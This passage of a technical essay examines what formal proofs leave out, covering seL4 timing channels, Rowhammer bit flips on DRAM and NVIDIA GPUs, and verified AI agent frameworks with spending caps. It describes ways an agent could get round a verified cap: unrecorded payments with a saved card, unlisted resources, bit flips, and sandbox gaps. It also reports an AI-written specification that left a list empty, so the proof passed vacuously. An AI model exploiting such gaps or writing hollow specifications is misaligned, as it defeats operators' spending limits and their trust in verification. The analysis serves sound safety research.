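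The kernel can prevent this by copying the data between two areas of memory. Sison puts the overhead at about 19 to 34 per cent per page, roughly the longest time the copy could take, based on a 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu. The slides don't give a baseline for these percentages, so they can't be taken as the slowdown of whole programs. Reserving some colours for shared memory avoids the copy, but wastes cache on boards with only 16 colours. Reading the shared memory in advance to put the cache into a known state still leaked when the memory area was too large. The team has therefore turned to Cheshire's divisible cache, and was adding the necessary waiting time when Sison spoke.

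### Outside even a finished proof

The current theorems assume a single processor core that runs one program at a time. Many processors can run two programs on the same core at once (*hyperthreading*), which Heiser and colleagues call fundamentally insecure because the programs share too much. Programs on separate cores can still signal to each other through the bus they share, and in 2019 no mainstream processor could prevent this. Heiser and colleagues thought that accidental leaks through the bus were probably impossible, because it does not reveal which addresses a program uses. Buckley and colleagues also exclude memory controllers, which sit between the processor and its memory chips.

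Physical channels are also outside the proof, because the model doesn't include a machine's power consumption, temperature, sound or electromagnetic emissions. An observer near the machine might learn something from these.

A program can also leak through its own behaviour, as OpenSSL did when it took longer to reject some messages than others. The kernel can delay the replies, but the system's designer has to choose a delay that is always long enough.

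The waiting times in the proof depend on similar judgements. Wistoff and colleagues measured a worst case of 21,755 cycles for a switch and set the wait to 22,000. If a rare combination of events made a switch take longer than the wait, the next program would start late, and the delay could carry information.

Sison and colleagues require an operating system's designer to have proved, or be able to reliably assume, that the relevant hardware features work. PlanV's verification would help with fence.t, but it covers the circuit's design, and a manufactured chip can behave differently.

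## What happens to a proof when Rowhammer changes memory that no program wrote to?

Most reasoning about software relies on the rule that reading or writing one memory location does not change any other. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* (Berger and Naseredini, 2026) calls this the locality assumption. Rowhammer makes it false, and *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the fault as present in nearly all modern computer memory.

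### Cells that leak

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the memory controller rewrites, or *refreshes*, every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds.

To read one cell, the controller first has to *activate* the whole row, usually a few kilobytes, by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each activation slightly disturbs the rows on either side and makes their cells leak faster.

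Suppose a full cell holds 100 units of charge, and the chip reads anything above 50 as a 1. If the cell normally loses 20 units between refreshes, it has 30 to spare. One activation of an adjacent row might drain an extra 0.0003 units, which does no harm. But 100,000 activations before the next refresh would drain all 30 units, and the 1 would become a 0.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs can cause such flips deliberately. As Berger and Naseredini explain, a program that activates the same memory row hundreds of thousands of times between refreshes can flip a bit in a row it never wrote to or even addressed. The program needs no special rights, and later researchers caused flips with JavaScript in a web browser.

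The effect gets stronger as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. The *Rowhammer threshold* is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. Laboratory measurements cited in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) put it at 139,000 in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power version for mobile devices.

More frequent refreshes would help, but they become impractical as the threshold falls. If one activation takes about 45 nanoseconds, 139,000 take about 6.3 milliseconds, so refreshing every row every 6 milliseconds would roughly have protected the DDR3 chips. With a threshold of 4,800 activations, the controller would have to refresh every row about every 0.2 milliseconds, some 300 times as often as usual.

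### Silent proofs and false premises

Timing channels and Rowhammer both lie outside seL4's proofs, but they affect the proofs differently. A theorem about a verified system has the form

$$H \Rightarrow P$$

where $H$ is what the theorem assumes about the hardware and $P$ is the property proved. When a verified kernel leaks through timing, its memory and registers can still behave exactly as the model describes, so $P$ still holds. The proof is true but silent about the leak, because $P$ does not mention time.

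Rowhammer makes $H$ false. The implication is still valid, but nobody can use it to conclude that $P$ holds on the real machine. The same applies to every other theorem that relies on $H$. For seL4, that includes both functional correctness and confidentiality, since both assume that the hardware works as the model predicts. Berger and Naseredini note that flipping one bit in a capability or a page table (a record of which memory a program may use) can be enough to give a program access to arbitrary memory.

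Suppose the capped agent's gate stores the dollars spent as a binary number, and the agent has spent 92 dollars, or 1011100. If the leftmost bit flips, the stored number becomes 0011100, which is 28. The gate will then allow another 72 dollars of spending, so the agent can spend 164 dollars under a cap of 100. The free weather account left the three numbers in $r$ correct, but a bit flip can make one of them wrong, so the agent can exceed its limit even for a resource on the list.

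Rowhammer violates the proof's assumption that its model of memory is accurate. An engineer can test that assumption by comparing real memory with the model. But activating a memory row once is harmless, so a comparison that used memory in the ordinary way would probably have found nothing wrong.

Rowhammer can also leak secrets. The chance that a bit flips depends partly on the data stored nearby, so flips can reveal that data. This channel is also missing from a confidentiality proof.

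### Targeted refresh and error correction

Manufacturers responded with several defences. Each is meant to let software keep relying on the locality assumption, provided that some new assumption about the hardware is true.

DDR4 chips introduced *targeted refresh*. The chip tracks which rows programs activate most often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. This works if the chip identifies every dangerous row in time.

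Targeted refresh often fails to prevent Rowhammer bit flips. Kamadan and colleagues tested 30 Hynix server memory modules from 2017 to 2022, all with targeted refresh. They flipped bits in all 30 on laboratory equipment, and in 24 on a server with error correction switched off. They point out that targeted refresh does not stop the cells from disturbing each other, which is the underlying problem.

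Servers usually have a further defence, *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits to repair errors. The simplest such code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If one copy flips and 111 becomes 101, the vote still gives 1, but if two copies flip and 111 becomes 001, the memory returns 0 without any warning. Real codes need far fewer extra bits, but they too can handle only a limited number of errors in each block of data. Error correction therefore relies on the assumption that few enough bits flip in any one block.

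Kamadan and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail as well. On Intel servers with default settings and all error correction on, they produced lasting bit flips within about two and a half hours, without crashing the machine. They used such flips to alter a stored public key, which a server uses to check signatures. The server then accepted messages that nobody had signed with the original key. They reported their findings to Intel and to the motherboard maker, ASRock, and both companies considered the issue out of scope.

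### Rowhammer on graphics cards

AI models run mostly on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. With error correction off, they found eight flips in four banks (sections of memory that operate independently). A single flip could reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent.

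NVIDIA confirmed the problem and, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, advised customers to switch on error correction. This was reasonable advice at the time, because eight scattered bit flips are very unlikely to fall in the same block of memory. The error-correcting code on these cards appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes, and it repairs one flip in a block and detects two.

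A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported thousands of times as many bit flips. The tests covered four banks on each of four NVIDIA cards, again with error correction off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 2 | 16 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
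| GPUThor | A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

Lin and colleagues report an increase of up to 23,500-fold, but they are comparing an A5000 with the A6000 in the earlier study. For the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,000-fold. The earlier figure of 16 flips per gigabyte is also rough because it comes from only eight flips.

Error correction depends less on the total number of flips than on how many blocks contain more than one. If $n$ flips land at random among $N$ blocks, and $n$ is much smaller than $N$, the number of blocks with two flips is about

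$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

A bank on the A5000 has about 4.2 million blocks, so 23,597 flips in one bank should produce about 66 blocks with two flips, or about 265 across four banks. Lin and colleagues found 306. A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, so if it has only two flips, the chance that both fall in the same block is about one in 8 million. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, which is why a defence that seemed almost perfect in 2025 was inadequate on the same model of card in 2026.

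Across all four cards, 387 blocks had two flips, which the code can detect but not repair. Two blocks had three flips, which the code cannot detect, so a program would have used the wrong data. With error correction on, the A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights on the A6000 despite error correction.

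NVIDIA was told of the problem in April 2026 and published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), an organisation that coordinates shared computing for research, passed the guidance on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises customers to restrict which parts of the host computer's memory a graphics card can access, to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how users share cards. A driver update does not fully solve the problem.

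### Counting activations

Newer memory can count each row's activations, rather than relying on guesses about which rows are dangerous. According to *ARTA* (2026), the memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, added *per-row activation counting* to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. As *Loaded Dice* (2026) explains, each row has a counter that goes up by one at each activation, and the chip alerts the memory controller when a counter reaches a set limit. The controller then pauses normal traffic for at least 350 nanoseconds so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk.

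Counting takes time even when nobody is attacking. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the average slowdown at 8.4 per cent and notes that the feature is still optional in DDR5. When Lin and colleagues published GPUHammer in 2025, they knew of no commercial system that used the feature. Manufacturers do sometimes accept slower memory in exchange for protection. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports that AMD slowed DDR5 memory to guard against a Rowhammer attack that had not yet caused any incidents.

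Exact counting makes it possible to prove properties of the defence, but in a public exchange in September 2025, two engineers disagreed about what such a proof shows. One pointed to MOAT, a counting design whose inventors claim a proof of correctness, and argued that if the proof was right, either MOAT was secure or one of its assumptions was false. The other replied that the proof only establishes a limit on how often a program can activate a row before the defence acts, and does not show that bits won't flip, because an unknown access pattern might still flip them.

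These positions are compatible. Let $a$ be the largest number of times that anyone can activate a row before the chip refreshes its neighbours. Let $B$ be the limit proved for the design, and $N$ the Rowhammer threshold. The argument that memory is safe has three steps:

$$a \le B, \qquad B < N, \qquad (a < N \Rightarrow \text{no flips})$$

The proof establishes only that the number of activations stays within the design's bound, $a \le B$. Knowing that this bound is below the threshold for bit flips, $B < N$, requires measuring $N$ on real chips. The last step, that no bits flip below the threshold, is a claim about physics, which *PVAC* (2026) states as the basis for counter-based defences. Suppose a design guarantees at most 500 activations and the measured threshold is 4,800. If denser chips later had a threshold of 400, the proof would still be correct, but bits could flip.

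Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, finds that existing physical models of Rowhammer, and of a related fault called RowPress, do not fully explain experimental results. The gaps concern which way bits flip, how many flip, and $N$, the minimum number of activations needed. Mutlu also presents new simulations that match the experiments, so the explanation is improving, but for now anyone who relies on a value of $N$ is relying mainly on measurement.

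### A model in which unwritten memory can change

Berger and Naseredini put Rowhammer into the model instead of assuming that hardware prevents it. In an ordinary model of a programming language, reading a location returns a value and leaves memory alone, and writing to a location produces one definite new memory. In their model, both operations have uncertain results:

$$\text{read}: \text{Location} \times \text{Memory} \to \text{Dist}(\text{Value} \times \text{Memory})$$

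$$\text{write}: \text{Location} \times \text{Value} \times \text{Memory} \to \text{Dist}(\text{Memory})$$

$\text{Dist}$ stands for a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An access first does what it should, and then a fault may change any of the nearby locations, which form the *victim set* of that access. The rest of the language works as before, so nobody has to model electric charge or chip layout. Berger and Naseredini checked all their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

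Their simplest example has two variables, $x$ and $y$, in neighbouring rows:

$$x := 1;\quad \text{while } 0 = 0 \text{ do } y := y + 1$$

The program sets $x$ to 1, then adds 1 to $y$ forever because its loop condition, $0 = 0$, is always true. It never writes to $x$ again, so in an ordinary model $x$ stays 1.

In the Rowhammer model, each turn of the loop reads $y$ once and writes to it once, and either access may disturb $x$. Suppose each access changes $x$ with probability $p$. After $k$ turns, the probability that $x$ has never changed is

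$$(1-p)^{2k}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this is about 82 per cent after 100,000 turns and 14 per cent after a million. An analysis that assumes unwritten memory is unchanged would not account for this decline.

A flip can also change which instructions run. If a program compares two variables that should always be equal, a flip in one can make the program run code it would otherwise never reach. A loop that should count down to zero may never finish if flips keep increasing the counter.

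### Keeping variables apart

Disturbance gets weaker with distance, so one defence is to leave unused *guard rows* between the rows that matter. Berger and Naseredini proved that this can restore a program's ordinary behaviour. Let $L$ be the set of protected locations, and $V(x)$ the victim set of an access to $x$. The theorem has three main hypotheses:

- **Faults stay within a radius.** An access to $x$ changes nothing outside $V(x)$, apart from what a write is supposed to change.
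- **Protected rows lie outside it.** If $x$ is in $L$, then $V(x)$ contains nothing in $L$.
- **The layout is complete.** Every location that the program reads or writes is in $L$.

Under these hypotheses, the program behaves as it would without Rowhammer. After any number of steps, the protected memory, the remaining instructions and the record of past accesses are the same as in the ordinary model, with probability 1.

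For example, suppose an access can disturb rows up to two away, and a program stores $x$ in row 10 and $y$ in row 13. An access to $x$ can disturb rows 8, 9, 11 and 12, and an access to $y$ can disturb rows 11, 12, 14 and 15. Bits may flip in any of these rows, but the program uses none of them.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the capped agent. At each step the program accesses some location in $L$. Any resulting fault falls in that location's victim set, which contains no location in $L$, so the protected memory is still correct. The program therefore reads the right values and takes the same next step as it would without Rowhammer.

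This protection uses a lot of memory. If every variable had the same spacing as $x$ and $y$, only one row in three would hold data. CATT, a defence from 2017, uses less because it places guard rows only between the kernel's memory and that of ordinary programs. The theorem also requires separation between a program's own variables, because accesses to one can disturb another.

The result also covers confidentiality. If the hypotheses hold, a program satisfies noninterference in the Rowhammer model exactly when it does so in the ordinary model. Separation does not fix an already insecure program, so one that copies a secret into a public variable leaks it in both models.

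### What a later discovery could upset

The theorem depends on how far the disturbance reaches, not on how likely flips are. It allows bits in the victim set to flip at every access, in any combination an attacker might want. A fall in the Rowhammer threshold could defeat a defence based on counting, but it would not affect this theorem.

New findings about chips are most likely to overturn the claim that faults stay within a known radius. This has already happened once, in 2022, when Half-Double showed bit flips beyond the immediate neighbours. Anyone who had assumed that only adjacent rows were at risk would have left too few guard rows. In the example above, if an access could disturb rows three away instead of two, using $x$ could change $y$. The theorem would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to that layout.

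Engineers have to measure the radius for each device, and the disturbance may be able to reach farther than it did in their tests. The gaps that Mutlu describes in the physical explanation are a reason for caution, because a complete explanation would give engineers a firmer basis for setting a limit.

The spacing of protected rows can be wrong even if the radius is right. Memory manufacturers do not publish the geometry of their chips, and a chip may store data in a different row from the one its address suggests, so rows numbered 10 and 13 could be physical neighbours. Berger and Naseredini leave it to experiments on particular devices to establish the rows' physical locations.

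The model also assumes that the chance of a flip does not depend on earlier accesses or change over time, whereas a real cell flips only after many activations have drained its charge. Berger and Naseredini acknowledge this simplification and expect the proof to extend to models that track past accesses. That seems plausible because the proof depends only on where faults can occur, not how often.

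The layout $L$ must include every location. This requirement concerns software, so no discovery about memory chips could make it false within the model. A checker can test it by comparing the locations in the program's text with those in $L$. If the program also uses a variable $z$ that is next to $x$ but missing from $L$, the check fails and the theorem does not apply. The proof about the agent's cap includes no such check.

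However, the model contains only one program. On a real machine, other programs and devices use the same memory, and their accesses can also disturb $x$. An engineer cannot identify these accesses from the text of one program. To apply the theorem, the engineer would have to include all of them in the layout or show that they stay far enough from $x$.

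## What do current proofs about AI agents assume about the effects they list?

A language model only produces text. To act, an agent needs a *framework*, software that turns this text into purchases, messages and file reads. Nobody can yet prove what a language model will output, but a framework is ordinary software, so researchers can verify it much as they would a kernel. Such a proof covers only what the agent does through the framework.

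In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers, who considered formal verification of security properties fairly important, ranking it ninth.

### An agent that may do anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. They believe nobody had formally verified an agent framework this way before.

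Their model includes no assumptions about the AI's intentions or abilities. In Dafny, the AI is a procedure with no body. The checker can use only the procedure's return type, *Action*, so the proof has to cover every value of that type at every step. If the type allowed only "read a file" and "call a tool", the proof would cover reading any file and calling any tool, in any order. The proof therefore applies equally to a confused agent, a malicious one and one far more capable than today's.

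The framework responds to each action with a *boundary event*, such as reading the requested file. If it refuses the action, the event has no effect. Let $s$ be the state before a step, $a$ the AI's action, $e$ the event and $s'$ the state afterwards. A safety policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$. For example, it might require that any file $e$ reads is in the agent's own folder.

The theorem relates an abstract model, which describes safe behaviour, to a concrete model, which describes how the framework operates. It has two premises:

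- **The abstract model is safe.** It satisfies its policy at every step, for every sequence of actions.
- **The concrete model refines it.** For every concrete step, the abstract model can take a matching step with the same action. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, so does the concrete step.

The concrete model therefore satisfies its policy at every step, whatever the AI does. The proof gives the actions from any run of the concrete model to the abstract model and shows by induction that each concrete step has a matching abstract step. Since every abstract step is safe, every concrete step is too. Refinement needed an extra condition in seL4's confidentiality proof because confidentiality compares two runs. This policy concerns one run at a time, so it doesn't need that condition.

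### An empty list that passed every check

PocketFlow's policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the framework, then compiled the verified code into Python.

Language models wrote the specification, the formal models and the proofs. An AI that can see the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property, then repeated the process with the code visible for comparison.

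One of the two test workflows read documents from an approved list. The policy template had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. The AI that couldn't see the code recorded each document as a tool call, so the policy restricted which documents the agent could read. The AI that could see the code detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The policy required every tool call on the list to be approved, and with an empty list that is true whatever the agent reads. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic tests meant to detect worthless specifications.

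Moon and Varshney propose another test that checks whether each list in the policy can contain entries. This would have caught the empty list. But if the workflow had also called ordinary tools, the list would have had entries, and the document reads could still have gone unrecorded.

### Effect exclusivity

The theorem concerns events in the model. A corollary extends it to the running system, with one further premise: every externally visible effect corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*. If $X$ is the set of effects the running system can have, and $E$ is the set of modelled events, the corollary is roughly:

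$$X \subseteq E\ \Rightarrow\ \text{every effect in } X \text{ satisfies the policy}$$

Dafny does not check whether $X \subseteq E$. If the agent can run its own Python code as well as use the framework, it can read a private file with that code without the framework producing an event. The corollary then no longer applies, although the theorem is still true.

Effect exclusivity is a coverage assumption. Moon and Varshney list ways it could fail, including direct Python calls, unrestricted access to files or the network, and bugs in the operating system. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what its process can reach. But engineers usually test sandboxes rather than verify them, and the Linux kernel beneath can have flaws. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, which let programs gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

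The model also leaves out concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware behaviour. Moon and Varshney compare this with seL4's exclusion of hardware faults and call it a standard limitation of formal verification. The comparison is fair for hardware, but effect exclusivity is more like seL4's assumption that its hardware model contains every information channel. seL4's assumption is false. Effect exclusivity might be true for a well-isolated agent, but the proof gives no evidence either way.

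Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions, but less convincing for the deployed system. A way around the framework may exist regardless of the agent, but a more capable agent is more likely to find it. Moon and Varshney point out that engineers can audit and repair such gaps, but they would have to find them before the agent did.

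### Applying the theorem to a spending cap

The only quantity PocketFlow's policy limits is the number of steps, but the theorem would work for money too. Let $b$ be the recorded spending before a step and $b'$ the recorded spending afterwards. A 100-dollar cap is the policy

$$b' = b + \text{cost}(e) \quad\text{and}\quad b' \le 100$$

where a refusal costs nothing. This is the capped agent's gate again, with only dollars counted, and the same induction proves that the cap holds.

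| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Recorded spending never exceeds 100 dollars, whatever the agent requests | Proved |
| The concrete model refines the abstract one | Proved |
| The Python program behaves like the concrete model | Partly assumed, since it relies on the compiler and on code outside the proof |
| Each event's recorded cost is what the operator pays | Assumed (accuracy) |
| Every payment produces an event | Assumed (coverage) |
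| Limiting dollars limits what the operator cares about | Assumed (right property) |

Suppose the record shows 98 dollars spent, and the agent can also use a card saved in an online shop. If it spends 40 dollars there without going through the framework, the record still shows 98 dollars, but the operator has paid 138.

The free weather account is different. If the agent signs up using an approved web browser, the sign-up goes through the framework and produces an event, so effect exclusivity can hold. The cap holds too, because the account costs nothing. Effect exclusivity ensures that the framework handles every action, but not that the model includes everything an action gives the agent.

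The danger is greatest with general-purpose tools. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the framework's guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on those commands. They want designers to offer a narrow set of actions instead.

### Payments outside the records

Stopping an agent doesn't recall the payments it has already sent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that requests a 200-dollar hotel payment. The reply doesn't arrive in time, so the business pauses the agent, but the payment may still go through minutes later.

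In their system, a payment service enters every payment in a journal before authorising it. To close the accounts, the service stops accepting new entries. Let $J$ be the set of payments in the journal, $R$ those that could still go through, and $E$ those that already have. Nandi and colleagues proved in Lean that after this point the journal no longer changes and

$$R \cup E \subseteq J$$

Once $R$ is empty, no more payments can happen under the earlier authorisations. If the payment provider truthfully reports what happened to each entry, the business then knows which payments went through.

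This requires *complete mediation*, meaning that every possible payment route goes through the service. Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs, one of which included an extra payment that bypassed the service. The total charged was 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, but the service recorded the same payments in both, so no rule applied to those records could have told the runs apart.

Nandi and colleagues also tested whether their proofs depended on their premises by removing eight of the stated premises one at a time, and the proof failed each time. Complete mediation was not among the eight. It can't be removed in the same way because it is a claim about how the model relates to the world, not a rule within the model. The researchers instead used Lean to check a counterexample in which a payment outside the model's rules leaves the journal unchanged.

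An earlier prototype, which ran in the test mode of the payment company Stripe, lacked this isolation. The agent's process ran under the same operating-system account as the payment service, so it could have read the service's secret key. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that this setup did not meet their assumptions. Their theorem also covers which payments happened but not their total, so it does not yet prove a spending cap.

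Accurate records are a separate requirement. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses Lean to check a model of how agents get permission to act. The model assumes that whoever issues permissions is honest, and the proof does not show that the approval service keeps its ledger correctly.

### From correct records to a safe world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states more explicitly what has to be true for a proof about records to protect anything real. In the system it describes, an agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects a formal contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the call if the proof is invalid. The paper's example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip and may commit at most 2,000 euros.

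Let $w$ be the actual state of the world and $s$ the system's record of it. Write $\rho(w, s)$ if the record is a valid description of the world, and $C(s)$ if the record satisfies the contract. *Adequacy* is the condition

$$\rho(w, s)\ \text{ and }\ C(s)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Safe}(w)$$

For the travel budget, a valid record shows at least as much spending as has occurred. The contract keeps recorded spending at or below 2,000 euros, so actual spending is also at or below 2,000 euros. The limit still holds if the record is too high, for example if it shows 900 euros for a hotel that eventually charges 850.

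The record must also remain valid as the world changes, a condition Ciliberto and colleagues call *fidelity*. If the agent buys something without recording it, the record might show 1,900 euros when the family owes 2,100. To prevent this, the agent must be able to affect the world only through calls that the Airlock has checked. The payment provider must also accept instructions only from someone with credentials that the agent doesn't have.

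This turns part of the coverage assumption into a question about who has access to an account. That is easier to audit than whether anyone has thought of every way to pay, because a bank can list everyone with access. No one can make a similar list of who could benefit from a hotel clerk's goodwill.

Someone must still decide what "safe" includes. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but mistakenly leaves out the requirement that their dates match. In their sample assessment of a contract, the parties knowingly accept the risk that the safety condition omits something important.

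### What formal budgets count

Recent budget schemes mostly count things that software or a provider already meters. *Concordat* (2026), a system for controlling how agents interact, limits tokens, tool calls and dollars. It has no price data for models, so the application has to enter the dollar amounts.

| Work | What the budget limits |
|---|---|
| Ye and Tan | Tokens, calls to outside services, iterations, web searches, computing time, dollars |
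| Talluri and colleagues | Iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries, handoffs |
| Khan | Dollars, as the model provider reports them |
| *Concordat* | Tokens, tool calls, dollars |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | Euros committed, in the travel example |
| Moon and Varshney | Steps |

None of these lists includes accounts, contacts or favours.

Much of the effort in these proofs goes into sharing a budget between agents. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 dollars could give another agent −50 dollars and end up with 150. The next version fixed this. Proving that the agents can never spend more than 100 dollars would have caught the mistake, but proving that the two allowances always add up to the original would not, since $150 + (-50) = 100$.

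In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) proved that a shared budget stays within its limit even when machines crash or lose contact. Their budgets are vectors, like $r$ in the capped-agent example, and they explicitly assume mediation. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), budget limits can only fall as agents pass work on, and each agent inherits the consumption so far. Neither limits a resource that is missing from the budget.

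Khan's proof of a dollar cap assumes that billing is truthful, that the provider respects the limit on output length, that the library never underestimates the input tokens billed, that the program can store the amounts correctly, and that prices stay the same during the session. These assumptions all concern the accuracy of the figures. They don't rule out spending outside the library, which the theorem doesn't cover.

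AcquireBound, another system by Zhu and Wang, comes closer to dealing with the free weather account. Nandi and colleagues describe it as quarantining what an agent acquires until the acquisition passes a check. This might catch the account, provided the sign-up goes through AcquireBound.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a much more ambitious programme. They want the developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, based on three components:

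- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the capped agent, the world model would describe what each action gives the agent, the specification would be the limit, and the verifier would check the induction.

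They argue that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Their definition makes the coverage assumption a requirement, saying that the world model should contain every possible future effect relevant to the specification and should overestimate these effects where feasible. Khan's library similarly overestimates costs, by default reserving four to six times what a call will actually cost.

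A model can also overestimate what people might do. If an agent emails 20 strangers to ask for help, the model can allow any of them to agree instead of predicting how many will. The proof must then hold even if all 20 help. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach because an accurate model of human behaviour might be too complicated for anyone to understand.

But overestimating works only for effects the model includes. An engineer who multiplies an uncertain estimate by six still has no figure for a resource nobody thought of. The most cautious option Dalrymple and colleagues consider is to use no world model and prove that the specification holds in every possible world. In some possible world, a stranger replies to the agent's email by sending it a million dollars, so a limit on the agent's resources would be hard to prove this way.

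Another option is to derive the world model from the laws of physics, for which Dalrymple and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. This could in principle help with hardware faults and side channels. If a model of a memory chip included electric charge, no one could use it to prove that reading one row leaves its neighbours unchanged. But the calculations would be enormous, and Mutlu found that existing physical models do not fully explain Rowhammer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building large models out of smaller approximate ones, but each approximation would need its own proof that it omits nothing important. They also note that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells.

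An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 99 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, but only 37 per cent if it is one in 1,000. Finding $\varepsilon$ is difficult. An engineer can estimate how often the figure for a known cost is wrong by comparing it with past bills, but there is no similar record for resources nobody has noticed.

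They also argue that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can inspect, and the people checking the agent's cap need one they can understand and trust.

Defenders of world models also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing down costs and physical laws, because other people can then check them. It is weaker for omissions, because a reader can't tell from a list of three resources that a fourth, such as accounts, is missing.

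### Limits on what can be proved

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a quite different argument that proofs cannot make AI safe: some safe behaviour is too complex for any fixed verifier to certify.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses usually have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to describe them. In Hasan's argument, $x$ encodes an AI's input, its output and a policy, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound proof system and any sufficiently large $n$, there is no $x$ for which the system can prove

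$$P(x)\ \text{ and }\ K(x) > n$$

Suppose a system could prove such a statement for $n$ = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one for such a statement, then prints the $x$ in that statement. The program has to contain $n$, which takes about 20 bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,020 bits prints $x$. This contradicts the system's proof that printing $x$ requires more than a million bits. The argument closely follows a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

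Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a behaviour $x$ complies, $P(x)$, without proving anything about its complexity, $K(x)$. For example, a log might list 1,000 payments, each a whole number of cents from 0 to 15, with a cap of 100 dollars on the total. Nearly all of the $2^{4000}$ possible logs comply, since the average total is 75 dollars, and most have a complexity of about 4,000 bits or more. A simple program can still check any of them by adding up the 1,000 payments.

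Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. But under the paper's definition, an output is already verified if any proof of its compliance exists in the system, so attaching the proof would not avoid the supposed limit.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can decide every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove. When the agent cannot find a proof, the Airlock blocks the action, even if it would have been safe. This makes the agent less useful but doesn't let it break the contract. When the model omits a resource, however, the proof succeeds and the action goes ahead, even if it is unsafe. Better software for finding proofs would let the agent take more safe actions, but it would not reveal the missing resource.

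## How far does the comparison between hidden channels and unlisted resources hold?

A resource missing from an agent's cap resembles a hidden channel in a kernel. In both cases, the proof succeeds because its model omits the source of the problem. If the resemblance extends beyond this, we should be able to learn about resource caps from fifty years of work on hidden channels.

| Verified kernel | Capped agent | What the two have in common |
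|---|---|---|
| Hidden channel | Unlisted resource | The model omits it, so the proof holds whether or not anyone uses it |
| Information-flow policy | Resource cap | The proof enforces it, but only on what the model contains |
| Deliberate sender | Goal-seeking agent | It may look for a way around the rule |
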